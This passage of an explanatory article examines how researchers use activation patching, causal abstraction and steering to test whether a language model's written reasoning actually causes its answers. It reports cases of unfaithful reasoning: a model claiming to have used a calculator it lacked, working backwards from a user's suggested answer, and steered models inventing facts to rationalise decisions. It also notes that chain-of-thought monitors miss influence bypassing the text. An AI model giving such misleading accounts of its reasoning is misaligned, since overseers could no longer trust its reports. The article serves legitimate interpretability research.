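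In another test, they removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their ordinary outputs so these heads couldn't compensate. The gap between the names shrank by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. This is good evidence that the top-ranked heads carry out the repair. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a researcher to supply the set S, which is harder for a chain of reasoning than for a circuit that others have already mapped.

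### When a component has no fixed contribution

Components can also interact in ways other than backup. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied the same task in GPT-2 Small, replacing heads' outputs with those from prompts where no name appears twice. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit in this way lowered the gap between the names by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the gap by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed, because without the circuit those heads push the model towards the wrong name.

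The direction of a patch can matter just as much. One name mover scored 2.575 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored its output in a run that lacked the relevant information, but only 0.294 when they spoiled it in an otherwise ordinary run. They trace the difference to interaction, the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model:

0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281

A researcher who ranked heads by the second score would place this one twelfth, although it ranks first by the other.

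They also show that an interaction can't be larger than the product of three quantities: how far the component's output differs between the source and target runs, how far everything that bypasses the component differs, and how sharply the later computation curves. The interaction is therefore zero if the later computation is linear over the relevant range. For prompts that differed in a single word, such as "manager" and "managers", the two directions of patching ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in one model.

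This favours experiments that replace one name or number in the reasoning over those that remove the reasoning altogether. For example, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's source and target runs differed in one fact and its consequences, whereas Sathyanarayanan and colleagues patched in activations from a prompt without any reasoning. But experiments with similar prompts can miss components. In GPT-2 Small, when the two prompts differed only in which name appeared twice, spoiling would have ranked all four of the circuit's "induction heads", which help to detect the repetition, outside the top 26. Both prompts repeated a name, so swapping activations between them hardly changed what these heads contributed.

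### Two rocks and a boulder

Patching experiments compare what happened with what would have happened if something had been different. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two problems with such comparisons, both long discussed by philosophers.

The first is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each enough on its own. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock and both rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one rock at a time would therefore suggest that neither broke the bottle. Similarly, a model might write "Ben has 8 apples" and, two lines later, "so that's 4 for Ana and 8 for Ben". If it takes the 8 from both lines and either is enough, removing one line doesn't change the answer.

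Backups are a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's rock is clearly the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Similarly, a model might take the 8 from its written step, but work it out from the question if the step is missing. The written step then produces the answer in a normal run, even though deleting the step doesn't change the answer.

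When Mueller wrote, researchers had found preemption in large language models but had no clear case of simultaneous overdetermination. The effects of components that do similar work usually add up, so removing one still changes the output measurably. A graded measure, such as the logit of 12, might therefore detect a contribution too small to change the answer.

The second problem is that dependence doesn't always carry over from one link of a chain to the next. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Without it, there would have been no danger. Reasoning models can produce the same pattern when they correct themselves:

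1. The model writes "Ben has 9 apples".
2. It notices the mistake and writes "no, twice 4 is 8".
3. It answers 12.

Without the mistake, the model wouldn't have written the correction, and if it had left the mistake uncorrected, it would have answered 13. But if it had written 8 at first, it would still have answered 12. Step 2 depends on step 1 and the answer depends on step 2, yet the answer doesn't depend on step 1. A researcher who tests only the links between neighbouring steps therefore can't conclude that the first step affects the answer.

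Mueller cites a result by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showing that dependence does carry over from the first variable to the last if every path between them runs through the middle one and the first can bring about every value of the middle one. Transformers rarely meet the first condition, because information can usually reach the output by other paths, such as attention to the question or to other steps.

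For the same reason, a step can matter to the reasoning without affecting the answer. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small model that can continue a numbered list. A method that kept only features affecting the next token found a feature for "the next number", but not how the model computed it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of the output, the results showed a chain from features for single numbers to features for lists of numbers and then to features for increasing sequences. Researchers who patch written reasoning can also record whether changing step 2 alters step 3, even when the answer stays the same.

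### What an unchanged answer shows

Because of these problems, an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the reasoning is decorative. Suppose that half of all written steps matter, and that a patching test shows no effect for 95 percent of those that don't. If the test misses only 5 percent of the steps that matter, a step that shows no effect is 95 percent likely to be decorative. If self-repair and duplicate sources cause the test to miss 40 percent of the steps that matter, that figure drops to 70 percent, but a step that does show an effect is still 92 percent likely to matter.

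This asymmetry depends on how often the test finds an effect for a decorative step. If side effects of the patch changed the answer for 30 percent of decorative steps instead of 5 percent, a positive result would be correct only 67 percent of the time. Predicting the exact answer, such as 14 when the step is patched to 10, keeps these false positives rare.

Positive results can also mislead if the rest of the model has changed its behaviour. In GPT-2 Small, the heads outside the circuit pushed the model towards the wrong name once the circuit was gone. Similarly, when a researcher wipes out a reasoning step, the answer might change partly because other components have started pushing the model towards a wrong answer. The size of the change would then overstate how much the step had contributed.

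Trying to prevent repair can produce another false positive. Suppose a researcher stops the model from using the words "twice as many" in the question, and then finds that the answer follows the written step. The step may only have been a backup that the model uses when it can't get the information from the question. In the table with components A and B, removing B after A lowers the total by 2, although B contributed nothing to the ordinary run.

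### Combining interventions

Mueller recommends removing components jointly, and activating a normally inactive component to see whether it produces the effect. Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large model. Even GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 487,344 sets of three. Combinations of written steps are easier to test, since ten steps have only 1,023 non-empty subsets. A researcher could delete each subset in turn and find duplicate statements that deleting one step at a time would miss. The later text has to stay fixed, because a model that continues writing after a deletion may state the missing step again.

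Deletion alone can't distinguish a backup from a route that the model ordinarily uses. The researcher also has to freeze components at their outputs from the ordinary run, as Gong and colleagues did. In the apples example, Ben's 8 has two sources, the written step and the phrase "twice as many" in the question. The researcher can block either source by stopping later tokens from attending to it, and can also freeze the components that carry information from the other source so that they can't respond to the block. The table gives the expected answer for five kinds of model.

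| Where the model ordinarily gets the 8 | Block the step | Block the phrase | Block the step, freeze the phrase's route | Block the phrase, freeze the step's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the step | wrong | 12 | wrong | 12 |
| The step, with the phrase as backup | 12 | 12 | wrong | 12 |
| Both at once | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The phrase, with the step as backup | 12 | 12 | 12 | wrong |
| Only the phrase | 12 | wrong | 12 | wrong |

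The usual test, blocking the step, gives 12 for four of the five models, including one that normally relies on the step. The four tests together give a different pattern for each model. Blocking both sources without freezing anything wouldn't distinguish the models, because every model would then get the answer wrong.

Freezing requires the researcher to know which components carry information from each source, and some heads may carry information from both. Conditional co-ablation could suggest candidates, since a backup for the step should matter more once the step is blocked. A frozen run is also an unnatural state, because the step is gone while other components behave as though it were still there. Freezing therefore makes P3 easier to defend but P2 harder.

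A gentler version changes the step instead of blocking it. The researcher patches the 8 to a 10, freezes the phrase's route at its ordinary outputs, and fixes the normalisation factors. The model should then answer 14 if it ordinarily takes the number from the step, whether or not it has a backup, and still answer 12 if it takes the number from the phrase. If it uses both sources at once, the answer is hard to predict because they now supply different numbers.

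## Proportionality: describing the cause at the right level

P4 is the claim that the researcher described the cause at the right level. Suppose Ana has 4 apples, Ben has twice as many, and they sell them all for 3 dollars each. The model writes "Ben has 8 apples", then "the total is 12", and answers 36. A researcher overwrites the vector at the 12 with one from a run where the total was 15, and the model answers 45. Even if the patch changed nothing else and the model processed it normally, the researcher still has to describe the cause. The patch swapped one list of several thousand numbers for another. "The model used the total" is a much broader claim, because it covers every list of numbers that could represent a total of 12 or 15.

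Philosophers discuss this problem under the name of proportionality. A proportional cause includes enough detail to fix the effect and no irrelevant detail.

### The pigeon and the scarlet target

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who pecks at red targets but not at targets of other colours. Somebody shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. Did she peck because the target was red, or because it was scarlet? Red seems the better answer, since she would also have pecked at crimson. Yablo held that the claim about scarlet is actually false. Woodward treats it as a worse explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, discusses his 2010 statement of proportionality, which has two parts:

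- (a) The explanation gives accurate information about when the effect would have been different.
- (b) It gives only such information, so the cause has no alternative values that leave the effect the same.

Whether an explanation meets these conditions depends on what we contrast the cause with.

| Possible values of the cause | Result |
|---|---|
| Scarlet, or any other colour | Breaks (a), because Sophie would also peck at crimson |
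| Every shade separately | Satisfies (a) but breaks (b), because scarlet and crimson have the same effect |
| Red, or any other colour | Satisfies both |
| Scarlet, or cyan | Satisfies both |

The last row is Franklin-Hall's objection. Sophie pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so this variable meets both conditions as well as red does. For any event, a variable that pairs the exact state that occurred with some other exact state that would have changed the outcome satisfies Woodward's definition, so the definition can't explain why red is better.

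One could reply that the scarlet-or-cyan variable leaves out the other shades. Franklin-Hall considers requiring the variable to cover every circumstance that would cause or prevent the effect. But Sophie might also peck if somebody fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her brain electrically. With this requirement, "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" would count as a better explanation than "a red target", even on a day when nobody fed or tickled her.

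Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends Woodward against both halves of the objection. He agrees that scarlet-or-cyan is worse because it leaves out the other shades. He thinks the long list is worse because we explain an event to find out what we could have changed to prevent it, and nobody could work out from the list alone that changing the target's colour would have been enough. Yablo himself suggested weighing proportionality against how natural a category is, but counting long lists as unnatural doesn't solve everything. In an example that *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* takes from him, Lucy drops a rock on a sandcastle. "Some object with suitable momentum" isn't a list, but it still seems no better an explanation than Lucy's rock.

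In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) presents a revised version of his condition as a way to avoid such problems. Blanchard explains that it drops part (b), following an example by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. If Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22, and X is in fact 3, it would be odd to insist that Y is 6 "because X is 3 or 22". The new condition favours variables that let us make claims about the effect without falsehoods or omissions. Scarlet-or-cyan now does worse than red because of what it omits. But the variable with a separate value for every shade no longer does worse than red, so proportionality permits the coarser description without requiring it.

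In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock gives a reason to keep the detail. A 32-pound picture hangs on a hook that can hold 20 pounds, and it falls. We could say it fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, or we could give its exact weight and the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. The second explanation omits nothing, and the exact weight is useful for other purposes, such as calculating the cost of shipping the picture.

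In his reply, Woodward agrees but adds that nobody has to go beyond the detail the effect depends on. The pressure of a dilute gas depends, very nearly, only on quantities such as its temperature and volume. Given those, the positions of the individual molecules make no further difference. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. For the apples, it would mean that

P(answer | do(total = 12), do(detail = d)) = P(answer | do(total = 12))

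for every detail d that is compatible with a total of 12, where "do" means setting something by an intervention.

Conditional irrelevance matters more for language models than for gases. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that a complete physical description would best satisfy the revised condition, and gives Woodward's reply that such descriptions are never available in practice. A complete description of a language model is available, because a researcher can print out every weight and activation. A researcher who talks about totals instead of vectors therefore needs evidence that the extra detail makes no difference.

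### Four descriptions of the same cause

In the apples problem, a researcher could name at least four things as the cause of the answer 36. A description of the cause is too specific if some of its detail could change without affecting the answer, and too general if it groups states that lead to different answers, as "medium total cholesterol" does in Dong's example.

- *The exact vector at the 12.* This is too specific if any other vector also leads to 36, and some other vector almost certainly does, because tiny changes rarely alter an answer.
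- *The content "12", however the model words it.* This is too general if "12" leads to 36 but "twelve" doesn't.
- *The whole step.* Here the cause includes the words "the total is". They might matter, since a model that had written "Ben has 12" should add Ana's apples before multiplying. But if "altogether there are 12" works just as well, the exact words are irrelevant and only the role of the number matters.
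- *The whole chain.* Now the cause also includes "Ben has 8 apples". To test this, the researcher changes the 8 to a 10 while holding the total at 12. If the model still answers 36, the earlier line matters only because it helps to produce the total. If the model notices that 4 and 10 don't make 12 and starts again, the chain is part of the cause.

Changing the content means changing the vector, so the two aren't rival causes. The researcher chooses between descriptions of one change, and the best choice depends on the effect. If the question were whether Ana and Ben have enough apples for ten children, totals of 12 and 15 would both lead to "yes", so the relevant cause would be a total of at least 10, just as the relevant fact about the picture is that it weighs more than 20 pounds.

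A single successful patch isn't enough to decide between these descriptions. It compares one vector for 12 with one vector for 15, and the model gives a different answer for each. As with the scarlet-or-cyan variable, the result is true of the two cases compared but leaves out the rest, which here are all the other vectors that could represent a total.

### Swapping the words and swapping the content

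Researchers can test the claim that the model uses the content "12" by copying in other vectors. The answer should stay the same if the vector comes from a step that expresses the same content in other words, and change as predicted if the vector has different content.

Unlike the placebo patch described earlier, a same-content swap deliberately changes the wording. The researcher needs both, because if "twelve" disrupts the answer, only the placebo can show whether the new wording caused this.

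Suppose the first patch comes from a problem where the total is 15 and apples again cost 3 dollars. Two more patches come from problems where the wording differs and apples cost 2 dollars. All four models in the table give the predicted answer, 45, after the first patch.

| What determines the answer | "The total is 15" | "Altogether there are twelve" | "Altogether there are fifteen" |
|---|---|---|---|
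| The number, however worded | 45 | 36 | 45 |
| The digits, with errors for other wordings | 45 | wrong | wrong |
| The digits, or the question if there are no digits | 45 | 36 | 36 |
| A result copied from the source run | 45 | 24 | 30 |

The content claim is true only of the first model. The second model fails the same-content swap, so the researcher should say it uses the digits. The fourth violates P1, because the vector carried a finished result along with the total. The first patch failed to reveal this only because both problems had the same price.

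The third model is the most misleading because it passes the same-content swap only by ignoring the patched vector and recalculating the total from the question. The researcher therefore also has to show that the new wording can change the answer when the content differs, which the last column tests. The complete test combines each of two wordings with each of two contents.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment with invented names covered only half of this test. Changing "Belk" to "Sorn" usually changed the answer as predicted, but each person had just one name. The result is equally consistent with a model that tracks who the mentor is and one that uses the token "Sorn" to look up a matching line in the prompt. An alias would distinguish these explanations. The source prompt could state that Sorn is also called Vey and that Tavo's mentor is Vey, so that the model writes "Vey" as its first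 step. If the target prompt also mentions the alias, patching in "Vey" should lead to Sorn's rival, Plic.

The result could also depend on the layer. In the lowest layers, where a patch is little more than a text edit, "12" and "twelve" may behave differently even if the model treats them alike in later layers. A same-content swap that fails at layer 2 and succeeds at layer 12 would suggest that the model converts both wordings into a common form between those layers. The content claim would then be true at layer 12 but not at layer 2.

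### Causal abstraction

Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea, called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. For the apples, the algorithm might be

total = Ana's apples + Ben's apples, and answer = total × price

The researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm to a separate part of the network, for instance the total to the vector at a certain layer and position. They also need a mapping from the values of that part to values of the variable. Many vectors map to the same total. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) calls the set of low-level states that map to one high-level value a fiber, so all the vectors that map to a total of 12 form one fiber.

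Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such mapping combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They connect the third operation to Yablo's pigeon, because merging values turns scarlet and crimson into red. The four descriptions of the apples fit this scheme. The choice between the step and the chain is about which variables to include, and the choice between the vector and the content is about which values to merge.

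The algorithm describes the network correctly if interventions on the two match. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, τ the mapping from network states to algorithm states, and ω the mapping from interventions on L to interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

Researchers check this with interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it has on another input. They replace the total in one problem with the total from another in the algorithm, then make the corresponding swap in the network with an ordinary activation patch. As in DAS, the score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

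Here is the calculation for the third model in the previous table, which uses only digits and otherwise goes back to the question. The three problems give six swaps.

| Target step and price | Source step | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The total is 12", 3 dollars | "Altogether there are twelve" | 36 | 36 |
| "The total is 12", 3 dollars | "The total is 15" | 45 | 45 |
| "Altogether there are twelve", 2 dollars | "The total is 12" | 24 | 24 |
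| "Altogether there are twelve", 2 dollars | "The total is 15" | 30 | 30 |
| "The total is 15", 4 dollars | "The total is 12" | 48 | 48 |
| "The total is 15", 4 dollars | "Altogether there are twelve" | 48 | 60 |

The accuracy is 5/6, or about 83 percent, even though the content claim is false. Only the last swap could reveal this, because no other swap involved a number written in words that should have changed the answer. A network that ignored the written total would still score 2/6, because the predicted answer stays the same in two of the swaps.

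Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the general point that such a score is an average over a particular set of inputs and interventions, so a different set means a different claim. Asiaee also gives a formula for the number of swaps needed to estimate the average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 738 swaps. It assumes that the researcher fixes the number in advance and doesn't stop as soon as the result looks good. More swaps make the estimate more precise, but they won't correct a wrong mix. If every swap should change the answer and 5 percent of the sources use words instead of digits, the digits-only model scores 95 percent. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for each combination of wording and content.

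### Can any network match any algorithm?

In the apples example, the researcher grouped the vectors by what the text meant. Often researchers don't know how a model represents a variable, so they train a mapping to make the swaps succeed, as DAS does with rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, one always exists that matches the network perfectly to the algorithm. The proof needs five assumptions:

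1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer keeps all inputs distinct, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the mapping identify the input from the activations, and the third lets it pick an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The mapping can then compute the algorithm itself. None of the assumptions is far-fetched for a language model. The second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice models seem able to produce nearly all outputs.

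The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. With a flexible enough mapping, language models with random weights reached 100 percent accuracy at completing a sentence with the right name. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100 percent at every stage of training. Linear mappings followed the model's real performance much more closely.

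This is the formal version of Franklin-Hall's overly general cause. "Red, or food, or tickling" groups things only because they all make Sophie peck. A sufficiently flexible mapping can likewise group vectors just because they produce the answers the algorithm requires.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They grant that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the mapping lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that this explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two answers are the same. If the child uses a general notion of sameness, this ability should extend to arrows. If it doesn't extend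 that far, the child represents sameness only within a limited domain.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues' own results support this reply. A mapping they trained on some names had low accuracy on others. But their mappings did generalise to new examples of the kind used in training, so testing on held-out examples of that kind isn't enough. The test cases have to differ from the training examples in a way that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, such as by using new names or wordings.

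Another reply is to allow only linear mappings. This blocks the proof, but the researcher needs some reason to think that the model stores the variable linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are inclined to think so but admit they can't formally justify it. The restriction also still allows parasite features, such as the supposed marker for a carried 1. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues also made that marker shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which carrying never does. If the same method can "find" variables that make no arithmetical sense, its success with a sensible one is weak evidence.

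A same-content swap of whole vectors largely avoids the triviality objection because it uses no trained mapping. The researcher decides that "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" belong together before seeing any results, and the experiment can prove this grouping wrong. To swap only part of a vector, the researcher can train a mapping on digits and test it on words. A mapping that merely memorised how to produce the right answers should fail this test.

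### From a vector to what the step states

A result about vectors supports a sentence such as "the model answered 36 because the total was 12" if the researcher fixed the grouping in advance, vectors within a group are interchangeable, and vectors from different groups change the answer as predicted in every wording. If the test passes only when the total is written in digits, the researcher should write only that the model used the digits "12" in that position. That may be enough for someone who wants to edit the model's activations. But someone reading the reasoning needs to know whether the meaning of the text matters, because they usually won't pay attention to whether the model wrote "12" or "twelve".

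For the sentence to be true, the written number must also determine the vector. The model could instead have recomputed the total from the question. To check, the researcher can change the number in the text and see whether the vector moves to the corresponding group.

Mistakes the model makes without a patch can add evidence. Geiger, Harding and Icard say an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. A researcher could collect unpatched runs in which the model wrote "the total is 13" by mistake and check whether it then answered 39. In these runs, no patch puts the model into an unnatural state. But the model may have misread the question and based both numbers on that misreading, so this evidence can't replace the swaps.

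Same-content swaps are also useful for steps that don't allow an exact prediction, such as the one about an ambiguous contract clause. The researcher can patch in several paraphrases of "the clause is ambiguous" and several versions of "the clause is clear". If the paraphrases shift the probability of the model's conclusion by 2 to 5 percentage points and the opposite statements shift it by 40, the content of the step probably affects the conclusion. If both shift it by 20, the researcher has no evidence that the model responds to what the step means.

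## Steering and text edits: whether the effect runs through the reasoning

P5 is the claim that the intervention changed the answer by changing the reasoning. It is most doubtful for steering, because researchers often add the steering vector at every token the model writes, including the answer. The vector may then change the reasoning and the answer separately.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) found an internal state that shapes both a text and its ending. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it" and produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the new line. A feature here is a unit in a second network, which imitates the model with parts that are easier to interpret. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features,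 the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". The early words and the last word changed together, but that doesn't show that the early words caused the last one.

### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation is the passing of a cause's effect through an intermediate variable, which here is the written reasoning. To measure it, a researcher has to steer the reasoning and the answer separately. In this invented example, a model answers "yes" in 20 percent of runs without steering and 80 percent with it:

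| Steering during the reasoning | Steering during the answer | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 35% |

For the last row, the researcher holds the reasoning fixed by reusing the text from an unsteered run, and steers only while the model answers. If Y(r, a) is the share of "yes", where r and a are 1 with steering and 0 without it, then

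total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 80 − 20 = 60

natural indirect effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 70 − 20 = 50

natural direct effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 35 − 20 = 15

The partial effects add up to 65 points instead of 60, even if the measurements are perfect. This happens when some runs can reach "yes" by either route. For example, these 100 runs would give exactly the rates in the table:

- 20 end in "yes" without any steering.
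- 45 change to "yes" only if the reasoning is steered.
- 10 change only if the answer is steered.
- 5 change if either is steered.
- 20 never change.

The group of 5 counts towards both partial effects but only once towards the total. If some runs needed both kinds of steering, the partial effects could instead add up to less than the total. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report such a shortfall when steering a model's refusals, with partial effects of 48 and 39 points and a total effect of 94.

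The share of an effect that the reasoning carries therefore depends on how it is calculated. In the invented example, changing the reasoning first adds 50 points, and then steering the answer adds another 10. In the opposite order, steering the answer adds 15 points, and then changing the reasoning adds 45. The reasoning's share is 83 percent in the first order and 75 percent in the second, so a study that reports a share should also report the calculation.

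The method also works with other causes and mediators. Zaman and Srivastava used a hint as the cause and the written reasoning as the mediator. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) applies the same three formulas to the activations of a single layer.

Steering a model's reasoning changes both the words and the activations at those words. Later tokens can attend to the altered activations directly, so the answer could change even if the text stayed the same. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards emotions such as fear while they made risky choices. In several tasks, steering only the reasoning had broadly the same effect as steering everything, and the paper takes this as a sign that much of the influence passes through the reasoning. That may be right, but some of the influence could have passed through the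 activations without showing up in the text.

A researcher can separate the effect of the words from that of the altered activations by copying the steered text into a fresh run without steering, so that the model computes new activations from the words alone. If the share of "yes" answers then fell from 70 to 55 percent, the words would account for 35 of the 50 points that steering added, and the other 15 would depend on the altered activations. Someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning could detect only the part of the effect that passes through the words.

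### A calculation, a guess and a step worked backwards

Steering and similar interventions can also show where a reasoning step came from. Lindsey and colleagues compared three pieces of reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how features influenced one another, then tested the resulting diagram by suppressing groups of features in the real model.

In the faithful case, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The diagram showed that it got the answer by taking the square root of 64, much as the text implied.

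In the case of invented reasoning, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The diagram showed no sign of a calculation, so the number was probably a guess. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could have missed a calculation or a statistical bias towards certain digits.

The last case used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model still had to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the diagram, features for "4" and for dividing by 5 led it to write 0.8 as the cosine, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, the reasoning changed too and consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, by contrast,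 the model always found the correct root and answer, sometimes after second-guessing.

This is good evidence against claim 5 for the cosine problem, because the text presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation when the model had derived it from the suggested answer. It doesn't settle P5, because the interventions show what produced the 0.8 but not whether the model then got its final answer of 4 from the 0.8 or directly from the user's message. A researcher could test this by changing the 0.8 in the text to 0.6 and leaving the suggested answer at 4. An answer of 3 would mean the model used the written value, and an answer of 4 would mean it didn't.

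The three cases show that such differences exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they selected examples where it worked. They also had a clear idea of what they would find. Because the method doesn't explain why attention moves information from one position to another, it can't show why the model used the hint.

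### Steering a decision before the reasoning starts

Two studies from 2026 looked for a model's decision in its activations before it had written any reasoning, steered that decision, and examined the text that followed. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied the choice between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and responding without one. Probes predicted this choice with an AUROC above 0.9 in every setting.

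In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. Steering towards a tool call at the highest strength changed 62 of 100 decisions by this model on one benchmark. Two other language models classified the reasoning and agreed on 58 of the 62 cases. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other 5, the model acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it.

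Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises a change that the steering had already caused. An equally good explanation is that the steering made the model write a bad argument, which then led to the tool call. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the vector acted on the prompt, the reasoning and the decision.

One comparison suggests that the reasoning contributes to the effect. With reasoning switched off, the same steering changed 29 decisions instead of 62, and steering away from tool calls changed 18 instead of 49. If the effect bypassed the reasoning completely, we might expect similar numbers with and without it. But a model that reasons also writes hundreds of extra tokens, and the vector acts on each of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning text.

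Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, argue more directly that the text doesn't carry the effect. They tested five small models on yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Probes could usually predict the answer from the activations just before the reasoning. They were least reliable on logical deduction, where written reasoning also improved accuracy most. Steering along the probe's direction often changed the answer, and it did so in two notable ways:

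- The model invented a false premise that supported the new answer. For example, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.
- The model wrote true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

Cox and colleagues rely on the second pattern, in which the premises stay correct and only the conclusion changes. If the written reasoning had produced the new answer, it should have changed to support that answer. Since it didn't, something else must have changed the conclusion.

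This is a good argument about those runs, but it doesn't extend to the ones with false premises. Anybody who believed that Messi played basketball would find it plausible that he shot a free throw, and the model may have reached its answer the same way. Another of their experiments makes this more likely. When they replaced the model's reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. Replacing the reasoning with dots rarely changed the answer, so these models could mostly answer without the text but would still follow it when it was misleading.

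Even the runs with true premises don't show that the model had settled on an answer before it began to reason. Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the final answer, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the choice directly. They suggest stopping the steering just before the answer, which would give the row of the mediation table where only the reasoning is steered. They would still need the row where the reasoning stays fixed.

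### What a strong push can show

In both studies, the steering vector is the difference between the average activations for the two decisions. At a strength of 1, it would turn the average "no" activation into the average "yes" activation. Esakkiraja and colleagues used strengths from 4 to 12, and up to 30 in one setting, while Cox and colleagues went up to 20. Taken literally, a strength of 12 moves an activation 12 times the usual distance between the two decisions. (Esakkiraja and colleagues explain their highest values by the larger activations in that setting, which suggests that they may have rescaled the vector first.)

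Grant and colleagues mention that other studies multiply a feature's natural strength by up to 15. To make the model refuse a disguised harmful request immediately, Lindsey and colleagues set one feature to 10 times the activation it had later in the same response. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) scaled its vectors to 3 percent of the average size of an activation and never more than doubled them.

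Strong steering can produce a behaviour that normally has another cause. Suppose activations along some direction lie between −1 and 1 in ordinary runs, and the answer changes only when steering pushes them to 8. The direction can control the answer, but its ordinary variation may have no influence on it. Better evidence would come from making small changes within the natural range, or from holding the activations along that direction at their average and checking whether the model's decisions become less sensitive to the prompt.

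Steering at high strengths can also damage the model. Cox and colleagues found that more answers became unreadable as the strength increased. As a control, they steered with random vectors of the same length as the probe's direction. These changed up to about half of the answers, as guessing between two options would. The probe's direction had a larger effect in all cases, so damage alone can't explain the result. Esakkiraja and colleagues used a vector for true and false statements as their control, and it changed none of the decisions.

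*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) shows why such controls are necessary. When the study looked at three kinds of example separately, steering along a random direction did just as well as steering along a direction associated with errors spreading through the reasoning. Steering along the chosen direction had at first seemed to raise the error rate from 5.3 to as much as 30.3 percent, but the higher figure came from pooling equal numbers of the three kinds. Their error rates were about 0, 0 and 94 percent whatever the steering, an average of 31 percent.

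Steering can change how much a model relies on its reasoning. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), a model sometimes gave the right answer despite an error that researchers had put into a step. Adding a vector at that step could make the model follow the error, and subtracting the vector could make it ignore an error it had followed before. A steered model may therefore depend on a step it would otherwise have ignored. This also affects the mediation table, because steering can change the model's reliance on the text even when the text is held fixed.

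### Sentences the model could have written

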